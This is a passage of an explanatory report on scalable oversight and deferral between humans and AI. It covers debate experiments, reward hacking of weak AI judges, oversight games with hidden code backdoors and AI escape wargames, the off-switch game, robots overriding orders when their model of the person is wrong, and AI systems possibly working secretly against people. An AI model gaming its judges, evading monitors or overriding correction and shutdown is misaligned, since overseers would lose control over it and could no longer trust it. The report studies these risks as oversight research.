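Older experiments had mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make people more accurate on questions about long texts. A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let the debaters see a text that the judges could not. Debate then worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. Hiding the text imitates an AI that knows more than its judge, but a real AI may instead be better at reasoning. The judge cannot settle a dispute about reasoning by asking for a quotation from the text.

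Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in which the debaters had no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

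| What people read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| A debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The improvements in the first and third rows were statistically significant, and are evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs even when the debaters have no secret text to quote. But individual judges still answered more than four questions in ten wrongly, compared with the five in ten expected from guessing. The people who read debates also started with a lower score than those who heard from one adviser. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, which are too small to rule out chance as the reason their final scores differed.

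AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one test, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. Designers who want to replace human judges with weaker models to save money can't assume that results from human judges will carry over.

Style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Devices such as jargon, padding and fallacies moved verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

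AI systems trained to win debates may discover such devices on their own. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The model soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers for training. But in early tests without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also left less room to explain a subtle error.

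### Whether the person is checking anything

A person working with an AI can score higher than either alone without judging the AI's work. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who could question a chatbot did better on difficult questions than the chatbot or unaided people. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

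Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the others. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and the AI is right on 60%, whether or not the person knows the answer. The pair will score

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68%,

which beats the AI by eight points. If a later AI is right on 95%, the same strategy scores 96%, a gain of one point. On the questions the person doesn't know, every error gets through in both cases. A combined score can therefore look like successful oversight and say little about whether people could catch a stronger model's mistakes.

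The message counts are not conclusive, because people may have asked more about harder questions. The pattern was also absent from questions about long stories, where people had five minutes and could not have known the answers beforehand. The explanation probably accounts for some of the gain on factual questions, but the chatbot may also have helped in other ways.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments, using questions with two possible answers on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people consulted GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than if they had accepted all its answers. People who also saw its arguments for both answers scored 73%. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025), these arguments made people more accurate on the questions the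 AI got wrong but gave no overall advantage.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. The freelancers with suggestions were right on 73% of the questions and those without on 74%, while GPT-4 was right on 75%. So after about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

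People's research often made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. The experiments used old models, lay judges and simple forms of help, so they are not evidence against a full debate. But they do give a reason to compare any method of oversight both with unaided people and with accepting all the AI's answers.

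### As the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the AI becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games, in each of which an overseer tries to stop an opponent:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy through discussion.
- In debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer after two debaters have argued.
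- In the backdoor game, a reviewer looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program.
- In the wargame, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

From the results, the researchers gave each model separate Elo ratings as an overseer and as an opponent. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it converts a difference in ratings into a chance of winning:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

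They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A line fitted to this data predicts how well an overseer of one general ability would do against an opponent of another. People would prefer the answers of a model rated 400 points higher in general ability about 91% of the time.

The estimates also allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. With the best number of stages for each game, the estimated success rates at a gap of 400 points were:

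| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate has the highest rate of the four, but a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time. The estimate for debate is therefore hardly better than guessing, while random play almost never wins the other games.

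The change in ratings is more encouraging for debate. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. If that continued, a human judge would not become easier to mislead as the debaters improved. In the backdoor game, opponents gained more from extra ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked.

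No people took part in these games, and the researchers told the models to act as opponents instead of training them to deceive. The rates also come from extending fitted lines, and Engels and colleagues expect them to be lower still for wider gaps. People's general ability cannot rise with each new generation of AI, so the gap between human overseers and AI will widen unless the overseers' help improves too.

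## Spending more compute on uncertain cases

A flagged case doesn't have to go to a person. The system can keep it and spend more test-time compute on it, which means computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. It can sample more answers to the same question, let the model reason for longer, or pass the case to a stronger and more expensive model, an arrangement known as a cascade. A simple rule can decide how much to spend:

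1. The model answers the question.
2. The system estimates how likely the answer is to be right.
3. If this confidence is above a threshold, the system returns the answer.
4. If not, the system samples another answer, extends the reasoning or calls the stronger model, then goes back to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, the system returns its best answer or withholds it.

Easy questions then use little compute, and hard ones get most of it. But if the model is confident in a wrong answer, the process ends at step 3, and on problems at the limit of the model's ability, its confidence may be no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

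### When voting helps

A system that samples several answers usually chooses the most common one, even if it gets no more than half of the votes. This method, called majority voting, works when the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. It may give each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, or give one wrong answer 50% of the time and spread the remaining 10% over others.

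| Answers sampled | Vote is right, if no wrong answer exceeds 10% | Vote is right, if one wrong answer comes up 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 25 | about 94% | about 30% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | about 14% |

Extra samples only identify the model's most likely answer more reliably, so if that answer is wrong, they make the error more likely. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of samples needed rises with the inverse square of the right answer's lead over the next most likely answer, so a lead of 3 percentage points takes about 100 times as many samples as a lead of 30. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method called adaptive-consistency, which saves compute by ending sampling once a clear majority emerges.

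*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Choosing the most common answer by vote raised this to 45%, but extra attempts had almost stopped helping after 64. More than half of the attempts were right on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where the right answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered. The right answer appeared at least once on 88% of the problems.

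A better way of choosing among a model's answers could recover some of the correct ones that majority voting misses, but not all. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered each of 150 questions 16 times, and the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the 16 answers included the right one only 43% of the time.

### Repeated attempts with a reliable checker

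With a reliable checker, such as a proof checker, one right answer among many wrong ones is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. But the checker has to be very strict, because nearly all the answers it checks are wrong.

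The formula overstates success when the 2% is an average over problems of different difficulty. Suppose the model has a 10% chance on a fifth of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each problem will solve only 20% of the problems instead of 87%. Attempts at the same problem are then correlated, because they all fail if the model can't solve it.

Real results show the same pattern. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B solved 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.4% in 10,000. Single attempts succeeded about 27% of the time, so the formula predicts that the model would solve practically every problem within 100 attempts. Bay and Yearick found that repeated attempts at the same problem were almost independent, so the shortfall seems to come from problems the model has only a tiny chance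 of solving.

### Reasoning for longer

A model that reasons for longer can correct an early mistake, but it can also abandon a right answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, interrupted small open models after each reasoning step and made them answer. On one set of mathematics questions with images, VL-Rethinker was right 70.5% of the time without reasoning and 73.0% after its full reasoning. It had the right answer at some point on 84.9% of the questions, so on 11.9% it reached the right answer but finished with a wrong one.

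Stopping a model at its first right answer requires already knowing the answer. Some of these early answers were probably lucky guesses, but luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because across the tests models lost a right answer on about 24% of questions where they had to write their own answer and only 11% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier.

The best length also depends on the question. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that overthinking begins at about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. Any fixed length will be too long for some questions or too short for others.

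### Choosing how much to spend on each question

Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *SVR*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to apply the stopping rule to its own work. After each attempt, the model gives a verdict on its answer and a confidence. It stops if the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 85%. Otherwise it revises the answer, with a limit of ten attempts.

The trained model averaged 56.3% accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems, compared with 42.0% for the original model, and used about three attempts per question. Voting among ten answers from a conventionally trained version was equally accurate but used twice as many tokens. When the researchers made their model use the same number of attempts on every question, its accuracy never exceeded 45.0%, because later revisions replaced right answers as well as wrong ones. On a set of school-level problems, at least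 one of the model's ten attempts was right 92.5% of the time, but its tenth answer was right only 73.6% of the time.

Under this rule, the model still accepted many wrong answers. It stopped before its limit on 86.3% of questions, and on 29.9% of all questions it stopped early with a wrong answer. So only about 65% of the answers it accepted with at least 85% confidence were right. Raising the threshold did not help, because more right answers then went through revision, which could make them wrong.

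Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, instead used a separate model to score each step of the reasoning. For every problem, their system chooses reasoning tools and a search method, and drops low-scoring lines of reasoning. It repeats this ten times, then returns the answer with the best-scoring reasoning. On 500 competition problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.8% with a single attempt to 65.4%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 71.2% to 81.4%.

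For Qwen, several fixed settings applied to every problem also reached 81.4%, so the adaptive system's advantage was that nobody had to find those settings first. On a set of 30 harder problems, the adaptive system solved four and the best fixed setting solved three. The gains were also smaller on the hardest of the 500 problems, where the scoring model was less reliable. All these results come from single runs.

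Checking can take more compute than generating answers. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) studies how to allocate a limited number of checks. Qu's system rejects badly formed steps without checking them, ranks the others by how promising they look, and uses more checks where the ranking leaves the choice uncertain.

| Method, with Llama 3.2 1B on 500 competition problems | Budget per problem | Accuracy |
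|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest-scoring of 64 complete answers | 64 checks | 42.4% |
| Majority vote | 64 answers, unchecked | 44.6% |
| Search that keeps the four best partial solutions at each step | 64 checks | 51.8% |
| Qu's method | 44.8 checks on average | 55.2% |

The checker here was a trained model that makes mistakes, and choosing complete answers by its scores did slightly worse than voting. Qu also points out that checks cannot recover a correct step that the model never proposes, however they are allocated. This limit was clearest on the hardest fifth of the problems, which a system is also most likely to flag.

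### Passing the case to a stronger model

A stronger model may propose answers that the first model never would. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from eight models and tested them on five sets of questions covering mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A cascade of the best two models for each budget was on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost.

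Cascades can also save money without improving accuracy. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models graded student work and passed uncertain decisions to larger ones. This cost 49% to 81% less than using the larger model for everything. Google's pair of models saved the most but agreed with human graders less than the large model alone did, because the small model's confidence poorly predicted its errors.

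Adding a third model to a cascade rarely helps. In Bouchard's tests, allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. To see why, Bouchard simulated confidence scores that were all equally good at identifying the current model's errors (an AUROC of 0.9). When the scores depended only on whether the current model was right, a third model helped on four of the five sets of questions. The benefit disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard a question was for all the models, because the cascade then passed on many questions that the later models got wrong too.

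Suppose a weak model makes 30 errors on 100 questions and a strong one makes 10. If their errors are independent, the strong model will correct 27 of the weak model's 30 errors. If all 10 of its errors are on questions the weak model also got wrong, it will correct only 20. Its accuracy on those 30 questions is then 67%, although its overall accuracy is 90%.

Models share errors partly because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same company or have the same architecture. More accurate models also agree more often when they are wrong, so passing a case to a stronger model does not necessarily produce a more independent answer. On some questions, nearly every model picks the same wrong answer. When models failed questions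 in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

If every model is wrong, no cascade or vote among them can return the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. A few of these failures may be due to errors in the answer key, and 17 is a small number for estimating a rate. But the result suggests that adding models will stop producing new correct answers sooner than their individual accuracies imply. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues,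 people's errors were less similar to the models' errors than a second AI's were, which is one reason to keep people as possible receivers.

### Comparing the cost with a person's time

If a reviewer costs an employer $60 an hour and spends five minutes on a flagged case, the review costs $5. The table uses the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, and assumes that an AI reads 2,000 tokens and writes 10,000, including its reasoning, on each attempt at the case.

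| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost of one attempt | Attempts for $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.005 | about 960 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.10 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.42 | 12 |

An hour of a specialist's time would cost as much as 144 attempts by Fable, while ten seconds of a content moderator's time would cost less than one attempt.

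The value of those attempts depends on whether anything can check them. With a reliable and free checker, 48 attempts with a 2% chance each would solve a problem 62% of the time. Without a checker, most of Luna's 960 attempts would be wasted, because the leading answer in a vote usually stops changing much sooner. The checker may also cost far more than the attempts. For example, cheaper computation lets a biologist generate more predictions of a protein's shape, but checking them still requires measuring the protein, which costs as much as before.

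Model prices are falling quickly. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than the version before it, and OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly matching the more expensive GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Reviewers' time isn't getting cheaper at the same rate, so for more cases it becomes better to spend extra compute than to defer to a person, even where the person would correct more errors.

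Suppose the $5 reviewer raises the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points and extra compute raises it by 10. If an error costs $20, the reviewer prevents $6 of expected harm, for a net gain of $1, and compute prevents $2. If compute costs $4 per case, it loses money and the reviewer is the better choice. If compute costs $0.40, it gains $1.60, so the system should keep the case. If an error costs $200, the reviewer's net gain is $55, while compute can gain at most $20, even if it is free.

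## What human oversight should be used for

This report has so far assumed that a person is worth asking only if they would answer better than the AI or know something it does not. That is the right test for questions such as whether a scan shows cancer. But it doesn't work for questions about what people want, because they are the source of the answer, or about who may decide, because a person can have the right to make a decision even if they aren't good at making it.

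### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an AI that tries to give a person what they want should let that person stop it. Their AI, a robot, is considering an action. The person knows what the action is worth to them, but the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

1. Act at once, without giving the person a chance to object.
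2. Propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.
3. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and the robot is 60% sure that it is worth +10. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A person who always judges correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth

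0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does better by waiting even though it thinks the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person who makes no mistakes is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

If the person misjudges a share e of actions, good and bad alike, waiting is worth

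0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong. So when good and bad actions matter equally, the game gives the same rule as learning to defer. The robot gains less by waiting when it is more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time | Waiting pays if the person's error rate is below |
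|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

Human oversight helps only because the person's choice depends on what the action is worth. If they pressed the off switch at random, the AI would do at least as well by choosing whichever it expected to be better, acting or switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the child couldn't tell whether something was wrong.

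They also consider people who err mostly when little is at stake. In this version, the chance that the person allows an action worth U is

1 / (1 + exp(−U / β)),

where a higher β means a more error-prone person. If β is 5, the person wrongly stops an action worth 2 about 40% of the time, but one worth 20 only about 2% of the time. This is plausible for choices that people understand. It is less plausible when they can't foresee the consequences, because the worst actions may then look harmless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human mistakes.

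### When the AI thinks it knows what people want

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a person wants from their orders, allowing for people sometimes giving orders that don't serve their own aims. At each step, the person gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does something else. Milli and colleagues prove that the best such robot never does worse, on average, than one that follows every order. In simulations, a robot that learned in a simpler way followed fewer orders over time, until it followed only the ones that were best for the person.

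One objection to relying on the AI's uncertainty is that once an AI has learned all it can about what people want, it no longer gains from letting them overrule it. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, after an article on the website Arbital. It does no harm if the AI has learned correctly, but an AI that has confidently reached the wrong conclusion will treat an attempt to stop it as a human mistake.

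That can happen when the AI's model of the person leaves something out. Suppose a car's software models its owner as caring only about travel time and cost. She keeps ordering the coast road, which is slower and no cheaper, because she likes the view. The software can't represent that preference, so it rates her orders as poor and takes the motorway. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models had gaps of this kind. The robots disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than they would have by following every order. Robots whose models contained irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

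Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect such gaps. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one individually. An adequate model can explain almost any single order, so if several can't be explained, the model is probably missing something and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. The check only partly answers the objection, because a model can explain every order and still explain them wrongly. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide which orders to follow, but should err towards obedience for now.

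Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, so an action that nobody would endorse, even after careful thought, does not accord with those values. A commenter on their article replied that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would say and act on that without convening them. Bridgers answered that somebody would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate, and keep checking because values change. But she agreed that people could be less involved if the predictions proved accurate.

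### The right to decide

For some choices, a good prediction is nearly as useful as asking. If an AI knows which music someone likes, it can choose the next song. Other choices require people to decide for themselves, however accurate the prediction. Even a perfect election forecast does not put anyone in office. Similarly, if an AI could predict with 99% accuracy whether a patient would consent to an operation, a surgeon who relied on the prediction would still be operating without consent, even if the patient would have agreed.

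Patients and voters keep the right to decide even when they choose badly, so evidence that an AI would choose better is not enough to take the decision away from them. This right covers decisions such as whether to refuse an operation, but not factual questions such as whether a tumour is malignant. A hospital could therefore let an AI estimate how much each patient would benefit from the last intensive-care bed, and leave people to decide how to weigh that benefit against other claims to the bed.

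The argument from authority is also a weak justification for most deferral. Content moderators and radiologists receive flagged cases because of their skill, and have no personal right to decide them. If the AI is better at those cases, the employer needs another reason to send them to an employee, such as a law that makes a named person responsible.

Respecting someone's right to decide can lead to serious harm, since a patient who refuses treatment may die. The right can also become a formality. If an AI selects the options, summarises them and recommends one, the person may simply accept the recommendation, as many people did in the experiments on over-reliance.

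### How to use people's time

Answering flagged cases is only one of the things that reviewers can do with their time.

| Use of people's time | What people must be able to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answering flagged cases | Answer them better than the AI | Misses confident errors |
| Auditing random cases | Recognise an error | Corrects few errors |
| Checking specifications | Tell whether a written requirement matches what they intended | Omissions are easy to overlook |
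| Setting goals | Work out what they want | People disagree and are inconsistent |
| Approving irreversible actions | Recognise a harmful action in advance | Approval can become automatic |

#### Random audits

Suppose an AI decides 100,000 insurance claims a month and flags 5,000 as uncertain. Reviewers who see only those 5,000 never see the AI's confident errors, so they can't tell how many of the other 95,000 decisions are wrong.

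Random audits of the unflagged claims can supply an estimate. If a share r of the claims is wrong, the chance that n random audits find no errors is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If the error rate is 1%, the chance that 300 random audits find no errors is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So if the audits find none, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If they find one, the limit rises to about 1.6%. These figures hardly change if the company decides 95 million claims instead of 95,000, so audits remain affordable as the AI does more work. But it takes about 3,000 audits without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

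The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, 300 audits that find no errors show only that the error rate is below about 2%. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who saw Claude Sonnet's suggested answers were right on 20.6% of the questions it got wrong. If auditors caught errors at that rate, the same 300 audits would show only that the error rate is below about 5%. Auditors should therefore judge each claim before they see the AI's decision. If they also judge a sample of flagged claims this way, and the right answers later become known, the company can check whether people still do better than the AI on flagged claims.

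A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on one kind of claim. If 5% of the claims are about floods, 300 audits will include only about 15 of them. Finding no errors in those 15 only shows that the error rate on flood claims is below about 18%. The company should therefore audit more of the kinds of claim where errors do the most harm.

#### Specifications and goals

A mistake in a specification can affect every answer the AI gives, so checking the specification may prevent more errors than spending the same time on individual cases. People can check a specification without being able to solve the problem themselves, as Szeider did when he examined the formal statement of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

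People may find it harder to state their goals. Bridgers and colleagues suggest how AI could help a group write principles for an AI to follow. Carefully chosen people first discuss a series of questions. The AI turns their answers into draft principles and shows how it would apply them in different situations. The people criticise the draft, and the AI points out where their criticisms contradict what they said earlier. This may reveal exceptions and conflicts that nobody had mentioned. But the AI can also influence what people say they want when it drafts the principles and challenges their criticisms, so they need a way to record their views before seeing its draft.

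#### Irreversible actions

When a bad action would do far more harm than a good one would bring benefit, a person can be worth asking even if they make more mistakes than the AI. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that an action is good. A good action is worth 10, and a bad one causes permanent damage that counts as −500. Acting without approval is worth

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9.

If an approver misjudges one action in ten, good or bad, asking first is worth

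0.99 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 500 = 8.4.

The approver is wrong ten times as often as the AI but still improves the result, because stopping a good action loses 10 and stopping a bad one saves 500. This works only if the approver catches most of the bad actions. Since 99 proposals in 100 are good, someone who approves everything will seem to be doing well for a long time. The designer can test approvers by occasionally giving them a proposal known to be harmful.

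DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends studying design choices such as approval, in which an AI could check with its user before any important and irreversible action and pause if the user reacts unexpectedly badly. The paper notes that such choices may sacrifice other desirable properties. *The Oversight Game* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an AI can keep human oversight to a minimum without losing its safety guarantees.

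### Auditing what people understand

AI companies now use AI for much of their development work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Anthropic also reported in August 2026 that Claude led 26% of its research and development work. This means that Claude did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result, though a person can approve work without understanding it.

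Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that human reviewers were paying less attention in public AI software projects run by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers may therefore be writing about as many comments as before, but on much more code. These are public projects, so the figures may not apply to work inside the leading companies.

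To find out whether people still understand the work, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits:

1. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and studies it.
2. At short notice, the auditor questions the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes. They must answer without an AI's help.
3. For every important part of the work, at least one of them must be able to explain what it does and why they did it that way. They don't have to explain a model's behaviour better than the rest of the field can.
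4. If they fail, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the work until they have corrected the problem. After repeated failures, it must also withdraw earlier releases.

A few audits can reveal a widespread problem. If people would fail on a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

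The people don't have to do the work better than the AI, so the test remains useful after deferral stops improving results. But someone may explain a design correctly and still miss a subtle flaw. As the AI's work becomes harder to understand, the company will also have to choose between slowing down and lowering the standard. Bodkin and colleagues want to keep requiring human understanding until there is strong evidence that AI can do this work safely without it.

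No company has tried the proposal. Companies might choose lenient auditors, and competition might lead them to weaken the test. Bodkin and colleagues recommend independent auditors and, ideally, rules that bind all competitors. They also recommend not punishing individual employees who fail, so that employees have less reason to cheat.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some that courts and schools use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to overrule it and stop it safely, for instance with a stop button. The law requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends.

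These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products (Council of the EU, *Timeline*).

Under Article 14, oversight should aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and should match the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. The article doesn't require the overseer to make better decisions than the system, so it appears to allow a company to concentrate on audits and approvals when people are no longer good at answering flagged cases.

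People who can overrule a system may not do so when they should. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and an overseer reviews 50 a day, they will see an error about once every four working weeks. They can know about automation bias and still not know which of the 1,000 decisions is wrong.

The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people who would each accept one false match in ten would both accept only one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent. But because they look at the same images, they may well make some of the same mistakes and so accept more false matches than that.

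*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's approach to oversight does not suit agents, which carry out long tasks largely without people and may take many steps before anyone looks at their work. The Act also assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release, but agents can adapt and use new tools.

### Handing decisions to AI

DeepMind sees AI systems far more capable than people as a serious possibility, and its plan does not rely on human overseers alone. If people are biased even on the smaller questions that AI helpers leave for them, researchers could try to measure the bias and correct for it. As a second line of defence, the company would restrict what the AI can access and monitor what it does, as it would with an employee it doesn't trust.

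Parts of this plan still lack evidence. In October 2025, Jain and colleagues noted that researchers had not yet evaluated several of the proposed methods, including iterated amplification, on realistic tasks. A year later, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading company using scalable oversight methods in production.

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers going much further and letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing risks and choosing strategy. It calls this "deferring to AIs", which is the reverse of an AI deferring to a person. Redwood expects competition to make it harder and harder for people to keep making these decisions.

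If people do hand them over, Redwood thinks it is safest to do so when AI is only slightly more capable than the job requires. Smarter systems would be harder to oversee and more likely to be secretly working against people. People would keep the long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth, and the AI systems would remain open to correction by people. The first systems would only need to be good enough to make each new generation more trustworthy than the last.

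Redwood estimates that, after a good start, these systems would probably have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over other developers, such as a month. The estimate is a judgement, and Redwood mostly assumes that researchers have separately ensured that the first systems are not plotting against people, which it describes as a large part of the difficulty. It warns that handing over in a rush would be extremely dangerous and that gaining more time would be much better. People would also be handing over work they cannot easily check, so they might not find out until much later whether the start had been good.

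Whether people should hand decisions to AI became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They think that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over authority. Supporters compare this to letting driverless cars replace human drivers once the evidence shows they are safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, objected to any "handover" of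 society to AI.

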